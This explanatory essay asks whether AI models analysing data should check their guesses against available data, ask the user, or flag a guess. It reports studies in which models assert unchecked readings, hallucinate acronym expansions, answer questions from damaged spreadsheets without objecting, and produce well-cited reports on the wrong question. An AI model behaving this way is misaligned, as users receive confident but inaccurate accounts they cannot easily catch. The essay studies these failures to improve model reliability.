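# Should an AI test its guesses against available data before asserting them?

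## What a model can do with an unclear term

People increasingly use language models to analyze data. A user uploads a spreadsheet or connects a database and asks a question in plain English, and the model writes the code and reports a number. The files often contain unexplained terms, such as abbreviated column headings or codes without a key, and the user's request may fit two different calculations. To answer, the model has to choose a meaning, and it often has data that could show whether that meaning is right. Researchers and product builders disagree about whether it should check those data before asserting anything, or whether it can just say it is guessing or ask the user.

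Take a small table of monthly sales, with the rows for April to November 2024 left out.

| Month | Revenue | chg |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 200 | |
| February 2024 | 210 | |
| March 2024 | 190 | |
| December 2024 | 240 | |
| January 2025 | 216 | 8.0 |
| February 2025 | 231 | 10.0 |
| March 2025 | 209 | 10.0 |

Nothing in the file explains "chg". It is presumably short for "change", but that leaves open what kind of change, and from when. At least three readings (possible meanings of an unclear term) come to mind:

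- the percentage change on the previous month
- the percentage change on the same month a year earlier
- the absolute change, meaning a difference in revenue itself, in the units of the revenue column

Suppose the user wants a short description of each column. The model could respond in four ways:

- Bare assertion: it writes that chg is the percentage change on the previous month, and moves on.
- Flagged guess: it writes that chg is probably the percentage change on the previous month, and adds plainly that this is a guess.
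- Question: it asks the user what chg stands for, and waits.
- Check: it works out which numbers each reading predicts for the last three rows, compares them with the column, and only then answers.

A model can combine these responses, for instance by checking the data, finding that two readings fit, and asking the user which one is meant. Each response also has a drawback, such as using computing time, trying the user's patience or putting a wrong number in a report.

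### What the data can settle and what only the user can

Now suppose the model knows what chg holds, and the user asks, "How fast are we growing?" The user might care about growth since last month or since last year, and the model can't find out which from any calculation on the table.

Data ambiguity is uncertainty about what something in the data stands for, such as "chg", and checking the data may settle it. Intent ambiguity is uncertainty about what the user wants, such as what they mean by "growing", and usually only the user can settle it.

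*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction for customer-service systems. Its example is a traveller who wants a "later" flight. In one failed run, the system finds out what the traveller prefers but then asks for a ticket number that it could have looked up. In another, it looks up the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. Li and colleagues also classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline service, by the source of the missing information. It was available through tools in 89.1% of the steps and had to come from the user in 10.9%.

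That ratio probably does not carry over to spreadsheets, because "the world" in τ-bench includes airline policy and the state of a customer's account, which is much more than the meaning of terms. Still, the ratio is evidence against the idea that an uncertain system should ask the user by default.

Their method also puts a number on each kind of uncertainty. At each step the system samples $K$ guesses at the user's goal (five in the experiments) and, for each guess $k$, estimates a probability distribution $p_k$ over what to do next. Write $\bar p$ for the average of these distributions and $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Then

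$$H(\bar p) = \Big[H(\bar p) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k).$$

The system asks the user when the part in square brackets is large, which happens when different goals would call for different actions. It consults its tools when the remaining part is large, which happens when the right action would be unclear even if the goal were known. If both parts are small, it acts. It deals with uncertainty about the goal first because what is worth looking up may depend on what the user wants.

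With a small model, this routing completed an average of 28.2% of tasks across the retail and airline domains. A version that could only ask completed 25.2%, a version that could only look completed 22.9%, and the unaided model completed 17.4%. The look-only version did worse than the unaided model on retail (15.7%) but marginally better than the full method on airline (30.0%), so which source of information matters more seems to depend heavily on the task.

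Calculation can't resolve every ambiguity in data. If a file has two columns with the same heading but different contents, the numbers may fit either one equally well, and the model then has to ask the user or whoever made the file.

### Why a reading comes before any looking

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text carries no labels for true and false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. After the words "chg is the", a phrase like "percentage change on the previous month" is a natural continuation. If the numbers in the table are in the model's input, they can influence the prediction, but nothing in the procedure makes the model compare the phrase with them before writing it.

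*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that three popular chatbots, when asked what "PGGB" stands for, gave three different expansions. All were wrong, and none of the chatbots asked for context. The paper explains such errors with a theorem that relates generating statements to sorting them. If a model's own probabilities are used to sort valid statements from an equal number of random errors, its error rate when generating is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting. This holds provided the model's probabilities match the training text reasonably well and there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Where there is no pattern to learn, the model sorts badly, so it also generates errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been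 pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A heading in one company's private spreadsheet partly resembles the birthday example. The training text contains plenty about what "chg" usually means, but probably nothing about what it means in this file. The guess will therefore sound well informed, though it is probably based only on the usual meaning.

Later training removes many such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring encourages them. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, which means declining to answer for lack of evidence. A guess can therefore never score worse than "I don't know". OpenAI illustrates this with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which its o4-mini model ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini by accuracy, despite giving far more wrong answers. o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24%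 right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong.

*ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational data analysis, includes the case of a user who asks for an "efficiency ratio" without defining it. One definition will usually be slightly more probable than the others, and a model that picks the most likely continuation will assert that definition every time, without qualification, even when the probabilities are nearly tied.

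Evidence from current models fits this fairly well. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on turning requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One request was for the "average rental price per day" of films. If two films each cost $6, one for two days and the other for six, averaging their daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. All four models returned the average of daily prices. Two mentioned that there was a choice, and only Sonnet also gave the other figure.

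In 204 such tests, the prompt asked models to state unsettled assumptions and supply other readings. The models named the choice in 38% to 70% of the tests. In cases where a model could compute both readings when asked for each separately, the models returned both 15% to 58% of the time. Sampling repeatedly did not help much. On 55 of the tests, five plain attempts by the same model produced both readings in at most 14. Most of the tests involve intent ambiguity, so looking at the data would not have settled them, but the models could have disclosed the choice and often did not.

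### What tools change

A tool is a program that a language model can call. With a code interpreter, the model writes a few lines of Python, the surrounding software runs them, and the model reads the output as text before continuing. An agent is a language model that works in steps like this, and its scaffold is the prompts and software that let it do so. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that agents adapt to intermediate results. This matters for the sales table because the model can now find something out after it forms a reading and before it asserts it.

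The model can then treat its reading as a hypothesis, a candidate answer with consequences that could turn out to be false. "Percentage change on the previous month" implies a particular number for March 2025, which the model can compute and compare with the figure given. A check is any observation or calculation made to test whether a reading is right. A check is discriminating if its result depends on which reading is true, and the revenue figures in the table are enough for a discriminating check.

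The scaffold can also keep a trace, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results. A model can generate "I verified this" as easily as it generated the guess, but anyone who doubts the claim can look in the trace for the code that tested the guess.

Checking a guess is different from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of its guesses at what a hundred column headings mean, and eighty are right, it is well calibrated, but the user still can't tell from the confidence figures which twenty are wrong.

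Agents with tools often do not check their guesses against the data. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took answerable questions about spreadsheets and damaged the files so that they no longer supported any answer, for example by deleting a necessary column or giving the same heading to two columns with different contents. Eight models then worked on the questions with Python and a command line. The best, GPT-5.5, still answered about 67% of the questions from one source dataset and 70% from the other without raising a valid objection.

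The models' scores depended heavily on the type of damage. On a scale where 100% means always stopping for the right reason, the models together scored 16.5% when information was missing and 0.5% when the file contained conflicting values or duplicate headings. About three quarters of the failures that Shi and colleagues examined showed no sign of doubt in the answer. These models are a generation older than those Xu and colleagues tested, so the exact rates may have changed. The scoring is also debatable, because a model got half marks if it noticed the problem, said so, and then offered a substitute answer, which some people would call the most useful response.

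### Check first, flag first, ask first

*APEX-SQL* (2026), by Cao, Fang and colleagues, is the clearest example of the check-first position. They argue that company databases are full of column names whose meaning shows only in the stored values, and that models without access to those values are "forced to guess". Their agent plans what the question requires without reference to any column names, proposes a role for each candidate column, and runs small queries to see whether the values fit. On this view, a guess about the data is a starting point, and a model that can run the query has little reason to hand the guess to the user.

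Those who would flag first object less to the guess itself. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) treat vagueness as a normal way for users to leave some choices to the system. Someone who asks for the average summer temperature in Copenhagen hasn't said which years to use or which months count as summer, and is presumably content for the system to choose sensibly. Gomm and colleagues would have the system choose and disclose its choice so that the user can object. Xu and colleagues would go further and give the answer under every open reading. In their simulated conversations, this took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question.

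In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) argue that a model should ask before answering an unclear question, because a single best guess builds hidden assumptions about the user's intent into everything that follows. They gave ten older models, from the period of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, a thousand general-knowledge questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified the majority of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, they nearly always did, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when given relevant passages. They also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their detection rate overstates how well they recognize ambiguity. *AgentAbstain* (2026) guards against that kind of over-caution by pairing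 tasks where an agent should hold back with variants where it should act.

Commercial products also differ in how they handle ambiguous questions. Xu and colleagues report that Snowflake's assistant rejects questions it classifies as ambiguous and offers alternatives, Databricks' asks a clarifying question if it is configured to, and Microsoft's follows whatever approach its instruction writer chooses. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification above giving confident information that may be wrong, but they don't rank the first two against each other.

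People disagree partly because they have different cases in mind. Cao and colleagues worry about column names, and Su and Cardie about questions like "Who was the president?", where no database holds the missing year. Gomm and colleagues themselves want the system to consult the user when a request is too vague to interpret, such as one for "the average temperature" with no place given. The real conflict is over a term like chg, where the data are at hand, the user is available and a guess is easy to label. The case for asking is that the user may know what the term means, but the user may have inherited the file from a colleague and not know either.

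## Is a clearly flagged guess enough?

A flagged guess seems like a fair compromise, since the user gets something to work with and knows not to rely on it too heavily. Philosophers have long debated what a speaker needs before asserting something, and most of their answers don't rule out flagged guesses. It is harder to say whether someone who could easily have checked the data should be guessing at all.

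### Why a flag seems to be enough

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) listed maxims that people generally expect one another to follow in conversation. His maxim of Quality includes the rule: "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." A model that has seen only the heading and writes "chg is the percentage change on the previous month" probably breaks this rule. If it writes "chg is probably the percentage change on the previous month, but I'm guessing", it makes a weaker claim, for which the usual meaning of "chg" may be enough evidence.

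*Knowing and Asserting* (Williamson, 1996) defends a stricter rule, the knowledge norm of assertion, which says that one must assert something only if one knows it. Williamson thinks this rule is part of what makes an act an assertion, much as the rules of chess are part of what makes a game chess. He compares asserting without knowledge to giving an order without authority.

The evidence for this rule comes mostly from how people talk, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects much of it. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. People often respond to a plain assertion with "How do you know?", and the speaker can't reasonably reply that they never claimed to know. If someone asks whether a shop is open, "I don't know" is a good answer, even though the question was about the shop and not about anyone's knowledge.

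Many people think it is wrong to say flatly, before a large lottery is drawn, that a particular ticket will lose. It almost certainly will, but the speaker doesn't know that. A model that has seen only the heading "chg" is in a similar position. Even if 95% of columns with that heading held the monthly percentage change, this one could be an exception. Under Williamson's rule, the model should not assert outright that this column holds the monthly change, however well calibrated the model is.

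On one view, a flagged guess is a different speech act from an assertion, so it breaks neither Grice's maxim nor Williamson's rule. When a challenged speaker retreats to "I think so" or "probably", listeners hear a weaker claim, and "How do you know?" would be a strange reply to "I'm guessing".

The philosopher Simion proposes that a conjecture is permissible only if the speaker knows they have some warrant for it, but not enough. The usual meaning of "chg" presumably gives a model some warrant for a guess about the column. A model asked for an obscure stranger's birthday has none, so calling the date a guess would not make it acceptable. The proposal also seems to imply that a model that has checked the column and found a clear answer shouldn't present it as a guess.

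In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), Lackey defends a weaker norm than Williamson's. On her account, speakers don't have to know or even believe what they assert, but it must be reasonable for them to believe it. One of her examples is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it anyway, because she recognizes that the evidence supports it. Lackey thinks the teacher does nothing wrong. This norm is convenient to apply to language models, because one can ask what a model's evidence supports without settling whether the model has beliefs.

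Lackey's norm also permits people to say that a lottery ticket will lose, though she tries to explain why this sounds wrong. It might therefore permit a model to say what chg means without flagging the guess, if one meaning were common enough. So she and Williamson may disagree about when a model has to flag its guess, but under either norm the user has no grounds for complaint once the model has flagged it.

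### What the listener takes a flag to mean

The user may still have a complaint under another of Grice's maxims, Quantity, which requires speakers to be as informative as the conversation needs. Grice noticed that Quantity can clash with Quality. In his example, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than the questioner needs, so the questioner, assuming the speaker is being cooperative, concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town.

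Now suppose the speaker has the friend's address in his pocket. He has said nothing false and nothing beyond his evidence, but the listener will wrongly assume he couldn't easily have said more. Similarly, if a user uploads a spreadsheet and the model replies that it is guessing what chg means, the user will assume the file doesn't settle the question. They might then spend an hour looking for documentation, or write to the colleague who made the file.

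A fuller flag avoids this. An AI that writes "I haven't looked at the numbers, but chg is probably the percentage change on the previous month" misleads nobody, though the user may well ask it to look.

Some philosophers think the standard for assertion varies with the setting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Goldberg's view that the evidence a speaker needs depends partly on what everyone involved can reasonably assume, including how good the available information is likely to be. Someone who has just uploaded a file can reasonably assume the model has read it. An unflagged assertion based only on the file's heading is therefore worse than it would be if there were no file, and a short flag can mislead for the same reason.

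Grice compared conversation to fixing a car. A driver whose car has broken down has some expectation that a passer-by will help, and expects more specific help once the passer-by is tinkering under the hood. Grice was tempted to base all his maxims on an implicit contract like this one, but gave up the idea because it fits quarrels and letter writing badly. Still, a model that has agreed to describe the columns of a file fits the idea fairly well, and it seems to owe the user some effort as well as honesty.

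### Is there a duty to look?

Suppose a traveller asks a bus station clerk when the last bus leaves. The clerk answers, "About eleven, but I'm guessing," without checking the timetable on the wall behind her. Most people would say she has done something wrong, even if the bus does leave at eleven, but philosophers disagree about what kind of wrong it is.

Feldman (2000), in *The Ethics of Belief*, would find no fault with what the clerk believes. He argues that people's epistemic duty, meaning their duty as believers, is to hold the attitudes that their present evidence supports. If her memory makes eleven o'clock likely, she should think it likely. For Feldman, whether she should get more evidence is a practical or moral question that depends on things like how much the matter is worth to the people involved, so he can still say that she is bad at her job. He separates the two questions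 because, whatever she decides about looking, she still has to decide what to believe in the meantime, and she can only base that on the evidence she already has.

Hall and Johnson (1998), in *The Epistemic Duty to Seek More Evidence*, think the duty to look is epistemic. They start from the common idea that believers should aim to believe all and only truths. More evidence generally serves that aim when a person isn't certain, so they conclude that people have a duty to seek more evidence about everything they aren't certain of. On this view, the clerk was wrong not to look, but she was just as wrong not to look up the population of Paraguay. A model with a file of 200 columns would have to investigate every heading it wasn't certain about, including ones the user will never read.

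One could reply that the duty is real but that other demands usually outweigh it. That is sensible, but it means those demands mostly determine what the clerk should do, which is close to what Feldman said.

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* ("zetetic" means concerned with inquiry), derives a narrower requirement from the question a person is trying to answer. She argues that anyone who wants to figure something out ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out, and she thinks this conflicts with ordinary norms of belief. Her example is someone trying to count the windows of the Chrysler Building in New York. The ordinary norms permit this person to draw conclusions from the plentiful evidence about other things on the street, but she will lose count if she keeps doing so. Friedman takes the conflict as a reason to rethink those norms, whereas Feldman would say that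 they were never about how to spend one's attention.

Friedman's principle fits the clerk better than Hall and Johnson's, because it gives her no reason to look up Paraguay, but it has two gaps. It applies only to someone who wants to know the answer, and the clerk may not care when the bus leaves. Turning round also isn't strictly necessary, since the traveller could walk over and read the timetable. Both gaps matter for a language model, because it is doubtful that a model wants to know anything, and it could ask the user about chg instead of opening the file.

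The first gap seems fairly easy to close. The clerk and the model are both answering on behalf of someone who does want to know, and that person's aim can give them a reason to look. To close the second, the principle would have to cover means that are effective and take little effort but aren't strictly necessary. That is plausible, but someone then has to decide what counts as little effort.

The clerk probably ought to turn round on any of these accounts, including Feldman's, which treats the duty to look as a practical one. The dispute still affects what developers should expect from training. If Feldman is right, a model that guesses honestly without looking is neither dishonest nor irrational, so training it to be more honest or better calibrated would not necessarily make it open the file. Developers would have to train it to look as a separate goal.

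### Does an unopened file count as evidence?

Feldman's rule is about the evidence a person has, so it matters whether a model "has" the numbers in a file it was given. In an earlier paper, *Having Evidence* (1988), Feldman took the strict view that people have as evidence only what they are currently thinking of. A very generous view would count everything they could easily find out. On the generous view, if the timetable gives 10.15, the clerk's belief in eleven o'clock is unreasonable even before she has looked, which is odd because nothing in her mind counts against it.

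So the contents of an unopened file are probably not evidence the model has. What it does have is evidence that the file exists and could well settle the question. This gives it a reason to open the file, but no reason to change its confidence beforehand. Suppose it gives the monthly reading a probability of 70%, and expects a check to settle the matter completely. It should then expect a 70% chance of ending up at 100% and a 30% chance of ending up at 0%, and

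$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7,$$

which is where it started. A model can thus state exactly the right confidence and still have an excellent reason to look.

The case is different if the whole table is in the model's input, for example because the user pasted it into the conversation. The model is then like the clerk with the timetable in view. It may not have done any arithmetic on the numbers, but it is odd to say that it lacks them. Revenue fell between December 2024 and January 2025, while chg for January is a positive 8.0, so "probably the percentage change on the previous month" doesn't fit the evidence. Feldman's own rule then counts against the guess even though it is flagged, and we can explain the mistake without a duty to seek more evidence. This conclusion is less secure on his strict view, because it is unclear what would count as a model currently thinking of a number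 in its input.

Agents often fall between these cases because they open a file but print only the first few rows. In the sales table, the first three rows are blank under chg. An agent that stopped there could truthfully say it had looked at the file, but it would still be guessing from the heading.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, has two rules that bear on whether a flagged guess is enough. One tells the model to fill gaps in its information from context or from trusted sources, such as file searches and web browsing, and to question the user only if it is still uncertain. The other, on factual errors, is slightly more permissive. It says that a model that lacks confidence in its answer should use a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently. The rule doesn't rank these options,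 so a flagged guess would satisfy it.

OpenAI classes the rule that favors checking as a guideline, which the context of a conversation can override, whereas only an explicit instruction can override the rule on errors.

The *Model Spec* also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Flagging a wrong guess therefore makes it less bad, but still worse than giving no answer. These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record later revisions, including one in August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so the current wording may differ.

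Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers developers passages to paste into their instructions to Claude, so its rules apply only where a developer adopts them. One passage, for coding agents, begins "Never speculate about code you have not opened" and requires the model to read any file the user refers to before answering. The ban on speculation seems to cover flagged guesses too, though there is an exception for claims the model is certain of.

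Another passage covers agents that handle payments or figures other people rely on. Such an agent may say a check was done only if a tool result in the same session showed it before the agent acted. Otherwise it must name whoever told it about the check, and it must say plainly if it skipped a required one. For long unsupervised jobs, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* similarly suggests telling the model to compare each claim of progress with a tool result and to say what it has not yet verified. These passages mainly govern what an agent says about its checks, so where no check is required, an agent that hasn't made one can comply by saying so.

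Both companies also give rules or examples for particular cases:

| Case | What the developer asks for | Is a flagged guess acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks about colleges in "Rochester" | OpenAI: answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another one | Yes |
| A user wants a poem in which every line has 9 or 13 syllables | OpenAI: write it, and suggest that the user double-check the count | Yes |
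| A user asks why one company wants to buy another | OpenAI: give reported and possible reasons, and say that neither company has confirmed them | Yes |
| A user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin" (a string of characters that a program computes from a text) | OpenAI: if the model hasn't memorized it, say so and recommend a tool | No |
| A user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for | OpenAI: ask for the name of the medicine | No |
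| A parent asks for a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine | Anthropic: take it from the product's label, or refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor | No |
| Someone asks for figures in a shared workbook that the documents on file don't support | Anthropic: put them in a separate, labelled what-if version | Not in the main version, even with a note |

Roughly, a flag is acceptable when the user can easily notice a mistake, or when a mistake does little harm. Someone in Minnesota will see at once that the colleges are in the wrong Rochester. But a wrong hash looks just like a right one, and a wrong dose could hurt a child. The poem is a curious case, because the model could presumably recount the syllables itself, yet OpenAI in effect lets it leave that check to the user.

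By this standard, the column chg belongs with the hash. Users who ask what a column means usually can't tell whether the answer is right, and a wrong one may end up in a report. Neither company's rules quite cover this case, because Anthropic wrote its read-first passage for code and OpenAI would apparently accept a hedge. A developer building a data analysis tool could adapt Anthropic's wording from code to data, though Anthropic also warns that instructions to verify can make one of its models, Claude Opus 5, check too much.

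Models don't always follow such rules. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole *Model Spec*, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Compliance with its rules on uncertainty alone could be higher or lower.

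## Deciding whether to check, ask or flag a guess

Even a model with a duty to inquire can't check everything, because each check takes computing time and keeps the user waiting. Under decision theory, a model should check a guess when doing so would reduce the expected loss by enough to outweigh the computing time and the delay. The expected loss is the probability that the guess is wrong multiplied by the harm a wrong answer would do. The reduction in expected loss from a piece of information is called its value of information.

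The same rule applies to asking the user. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) study agents on long office and programming tasks. They write that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. They list three drawbacks: questions interrupt the user, hold up the work until the answer arrives, and make the user trust the agent less if there are too many.

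### A worked example

Suppose a model has to interpret "chg" and assigns its best reading a probability of 0.6. If it asserts that reading and is wrong, someone will later spend 10 minutes finding and fixing the error. All the times here are invented.

- Assert the best reading: it is wrong 40% of the time, so the expected cost is 0.4 × 10 = 4.0.
- Flag it as a guess: reading and considering the flag costs the user 1. The user catches 70% of errors, so 30% get through, and the total is 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.2.
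- Ask: the interruption costs 2.0, and the user knows the answer.
- Check: running the code costs 0.2 and leaves a 2% chance of error, so the total is 0.2 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.4.

Checking is easily the best choice. Even if the figure for running the code were eight times as high, the total would be 1.8, which is still lower than the total for asking.

Now suppose the revenue column is missing, so nothing in the file can distinguish between the readings. A check then incurs a loss of 0.2 without helping the model identify the right reading, and asking becomes the best choice. If the user is also away, and waiting for a reply raises the loss from asking to 6, the model should flag its guess.

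| Situation | Assert | Flag | Ask | Check, then assert | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data can settle it, user available | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | Check |
| The data can't settle it, user available | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 | Ask |
| The data can't settle it, user away | 4.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 4.2 | Flag |

A model often doesn't know in advance whether the data will settle the matter. But if a check fails, the model can still ask, having wasted only 0.2. Let $q$ be the probability that the check succeeds. Checking first and asking only if the check fails costs

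$$0.2 + 0.2q + 2.0(1-q),$$

which is less than 2.0 whenever $q$ is above 1/9. So a cheap check can be worth trying even when it will probably fail. This is a good argument for looking before asking, at least where looking is as cheap as it is with a small spreadsheet.

The result for flagging depends heavily on how many errors users catch, and 70% is probably too high an estimate for column descriptions. If users caught only 20% of errors, the expected loss from flagging would be 4.2, slightly more than from asserting the guess outright.

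The best choice also depends on the model's confidence. If no check is possible and the user is available, the best choice under these penalties is to assert when the most likely reading has a probability above about 0.86, flag the guess between about 0.67 and 0.86, and ask below that. If a check is possible, the model should skip it only when its confidence is above 0.96.

An overconfident model will apply the rule and get the wrong result. If it assigns a probability of 0.97 to a reading that deserves 0.6, it will calculate an expected loss of 0.3 from asserting, skip the check, and lose 4.0 on average. A developer could guard against this by having the model run checks that take very little effort even when it seems sure.

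Whether to check also depends on how much harm a wrong claim would do. If the loss from a wrong claim is only 0.5, asserting the guess has an expected loss of 0.20 and checking has one of 0.21, so the check isn't worth making. A model can therefore skip checking headings that nobody will read.

### Free evidence and the ideal reasoner

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an ideal reasoner. (Utility measures how good an outcome is, so reducing expected loss raises expected utility.) The idea behind the proof is that a reasoner who has looked can still do whatever it would have done without looking. Write $a$ for an action, $e$ for a possible result of the check, and $EU(a \mid e)$ for the expected utility of the action given that result. Then

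$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e) \;\le\; \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e).$$

On the left, the reasoner picks one action before seeing the result, while on the right, it picks the best action after seeing the result. The two sides are equal only if the same action is best whatever the result.

For example, suppose there are two readings with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the model must assert one of them. A free check that points to the right reading 80% of the time would cut the chance of error from 40% to 20%, and the expected loss from 4.0 to 2.0. A check that was right only 55% of the time would neither help nor hurt, because the first reading would still be more likely whatever the result.

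The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The evidence costs nothing, in time as well as money.
- The reasoner revises its probabilities correctly in light of the result, then takes the action with the highest expected utility, and knows in advance that it will do both.
- Looking changes neither the facts nor the actions available.

The guarantee is also only about the average over possible results. Any particular check may still mislead.

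Language models are not ideal reasoners. A model that reads an irrelevant table may use it in its answer, and some of the experiments below suggest that models can do worse after seeing more data. So the theorem explains why looking at the data is usually a good idea, but it doesn't guarantee that a given model will benefit.

### Which question to ask first

A request may be unclear in several ways at once. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, propose asking first about whatever has the highest expected information gain, meaning the average amount by which the answer would reduce uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by its entropy, $H$. If $Y$ is the query the user wants and $X$ is the answer to a question, the gain is

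$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - \sum_x P(x)\,H(Y \mid X = x).$$

Their example is the request "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales", for which a system is considering four database queries:

| Query | Joining date | Columns shown | Department | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 1 January 2020 | All | Sales | 0.4 |
| 2 | After 1 January 2020 | ID and name | Sales | 0.2 |
| 3 | From 1 January 2021 | All | Sales | 0.2 |
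| 4 | From 1 January 2021 | ID and name | Sales or marketing | 0.2 |

The entropy of these probabilities is 1.922 bits. Suppose the system asks which departments to include. With 80% probability, the user says sales only, which leaves the first three queries and an entropy of 1.5 bits. With 20% probability, the user includes marketing, which leaves only the fourth query and no uncertainty. The expected entropy after the answer is therefore 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.2 bits, and the gain is 0.722 bits.

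The same calculation gives 0.971 bits for a question about the joining date, because that question splits the probabilities more evenly, 0.6 to 0.4. The system should therefore ask about the date before the department. After each answer, it discards the queries that no longer fit and rescales the remaining probabilities. It stops when one query's probability passes a fixed threshold or nothing is left to clarify.

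Expected information gain is easier to calculate than the value of information because it ignores how much harm mistakes do. A question about which columns to show has the same expected gain as the question about the date, 0.971 bits. But a mistake about the date is worse, because it puts the wrong people on the list, while a mistake about the columns only shows too much or too little about the right people. The threshold should also depend on the harm a mistake would do and the burden of asking. With the values in the worked example, asserting becomes better than asking once the probability of the best reading passes 0.8.

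The formula can also rank checks. A check that isn't discriminating has a gain of zero.

### Do agents notice that they are guessing?

None of these rules helps an agent that doesn't notice anything is unclear. Wen, Dong and colleagues studied this problem in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), using three deep-research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They first examined real conversations in which junior researchers had reworded a question after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases the final wording added something, usually the scope of the question (such as a period or place), a technical term, or a preference about the answer. They then removed these kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks and sorted the agents' responses by whether the agent asked about the missing detail, made an assumption, or didn't notice the gap.

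The table gives the results for the vaguest versions of the questions. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

On one benchmark, the vaguest versions of the questions cut the agents' scores by 60% to 65%. Yet the sources the agents cited supported their claims about as often as before, so a reader would have seen a well-documented report and little sign that it answered a different question. In one case, the full question was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83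 to 0.42.

The scoring is somewhat harsh because it compares each answer with a question the agent never saw. Someone who really asked the vaguer question about bleeding might have been happy with the answer.

Stating an assumption did not seem to help. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed no gap. But Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed only the more serious gaps. If so, we can't conclude much from the comparison about whether stating assumptions is a good habit.

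*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or preparing a sales report. Each task also had six less informative versions, in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) were either vague or missing. Five models, each in four scaffolds, attempted the original and the six other versions of every task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and kept to the constraints.

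Because nobody answered the agents' questions, Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. When an agent asked a question, they replaced its result with the average for the same model and scaffold on the complete version of the task.

| What was unclear | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | |
| Goal vague | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
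| Context vague | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints vague | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Most of the estimated gains are small, largely because the agents seldom asked. They asked in about 9% to 11% of the unclear runs in three of the scaffolds (the software around the model), and in 27% in the fourth. The scaffold affected this rate more than the model did, so a developer who wants an agent to ask more often might start by changing the scaffold.

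An agent can't knowingly obey a rule nobody has told it, so the zero for missing constraints is not as bad as it looks. It is more worrying that the agents finished 77.5% of these tasks and rarely asked whether anything was off limits. An agent that doesn't know a rule exists will put the expected loss from breaking it near zero, and will then go ahead if it follows the decision rule.

### What questions are worth in practice

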